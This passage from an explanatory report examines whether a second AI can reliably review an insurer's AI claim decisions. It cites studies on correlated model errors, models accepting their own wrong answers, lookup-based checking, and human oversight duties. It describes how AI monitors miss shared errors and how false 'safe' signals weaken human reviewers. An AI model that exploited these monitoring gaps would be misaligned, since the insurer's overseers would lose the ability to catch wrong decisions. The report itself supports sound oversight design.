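| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of eleven had the most independent evidence, but three leading models did slightly better, so the insurer shouldn't choose a reviewer for its independence alone.

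Other studies have found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

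Even unanimous agreement among AI reviewers can be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and when they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent.

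Some shared errors occur because certain cases are hard for every model, and others probably come from similar training. The cause doesn't matter to the insurer, because the customer gets the same wrong letter either way.

None of these experiments involved insurance claims, and the overlap could be smaller there. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside reviewer did no better than the original model.

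Shared errors also determine what happens when a warning signal is wrong. Suppose the insurer shows its handlers a signal from a second AI that flags 360 of the 1,000 wrong decisions and marks the other 640 as safe. Handlers catch 90% of the wrong decisions that are flagged, up from 60% without a signal. If a false "safe" mark lowers their detection rate to 40%, they catch 324 + 256 = 580 in total, 20 fewer than with no signal. The signal helps only if they still catch more than about 43% of the wrong decisions it marks as safe. A screen that shows warnings but never displays "safe" might reduce this risk, although handlers could come to read the absence of a warning as approval.

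### Checking against documents

An AI reviewer can check claims against a source instead of relying on its own judgement. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs containing financial figures for three companies, some with planted errors. Each lookup let it compare a figure with the company's official filing. Without lookups, the reviewer caught none of the faulty briefs. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each result is based on only 25 faulty briefs, but detection clearly improved with more lookups.

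A refusal letter that cites an exclusion is a similar case. The insurer could have the reviewer open the customer's policy, find the clause and show it next to the letter. This would catch an invented exclusion even if both AI systems would otherwise have accepted the letter. The check wouldn't help if both systems used the same outdated document store, so the reviewer needs its own copy of the current policies.

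Asking an AI to solve the problem again is much less effective. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. When a model started over without seeing its wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

A narrower test did better. The researchers had the model identify a visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. The model then withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. Similarly, when a claim is disputed, the insurer could have the reviewer check whether the suitcase was in a locked car, which the exclusion depends on, rather than whether the refusal is correct.

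### Verifying the reviewer

The third premise is realistic, but it requires people who can do the work without AI. To measure the reviewer's detection rate, the insurer needs decisions that somebody knows to be wrong. If the reviewer caught 36 of 100 such decisions, its true detection rate would probably be between 27% and 46%. That range is narrow enough to reject a claim that the reviewer catches 90% of wrong decisions. At 20 minutes per decision, experts would need about 33 hours to establish the right answers. The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever either AI changed.

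The test should include real mistakes by the insurer's own AI as well as planted ones. In the medical image study, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepted half of the errors it hadn't made would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The effect may be smaller in larger models, but a test built only from errors people invent could make a reviewer look much better than it is.

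A second AI can't provide the right answers for this test, because it may share the reviewer's mistakes. Experienced handlers could provide many of the answers. But if handlers can no longer decide claims on their own, the company also loses its means of checking the reviewer.

### Who is responsible?

It is easier for a company to name someone responsible for an AI reviewer than to give that person a real chance of preventing mistakes. If the insurer kept only two experts to answer for 60,000 outputs a day, they would have the authority to stop the system but little idea when to do so. Buying a reviewer wouldn't by itself satisfy Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

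For routine letters, one person can reasonably be responsible for the process as a whole. That person would set an error limit, see the results of random checks, and stop the assistant if it exceeded the limit. But a patient who is refused payment for an operation needs someone who has read the file and can reverse the decision. An AI reviewer can only help that person prepare.

### Letting AI close flags

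The most direct way to replace experts is to let AI close handlers' flags. The insurer's experts get 5,550 flags a month, of which 4,950 are false alarms. An AI that closed 80% of those false alarms would save about 1,320 expert hours, worth about $147,000. But each flag it closed on a real fault would cost the insurer $1,000. The AI would therefore lose the insurer money if it closed more than about 147 of the 600 flags on real faults, or roughly a quarter.

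If the AI reviewer shared the first AI's errors as often as the judges in the experiment did, it would dismiss 384 of them. The number could be lower, because the handler's objection might help it detect the error. The insurer can measure this by running the reviewer alongside its experts for a month without letting it close anything.

Using AI to prepare flags is safer. It could group reports of the same fault, retrieve the relevant policy clause, and show where the letter and the policy differ. If this cut the average check from 20 minutes to 10, it would free 925 hours a month, about as much time as six of the twelve experts have for flags. The experts would still make each decision, and should open the policy themselves in a random sample of cases to check that the AI has retrieved the right clause.
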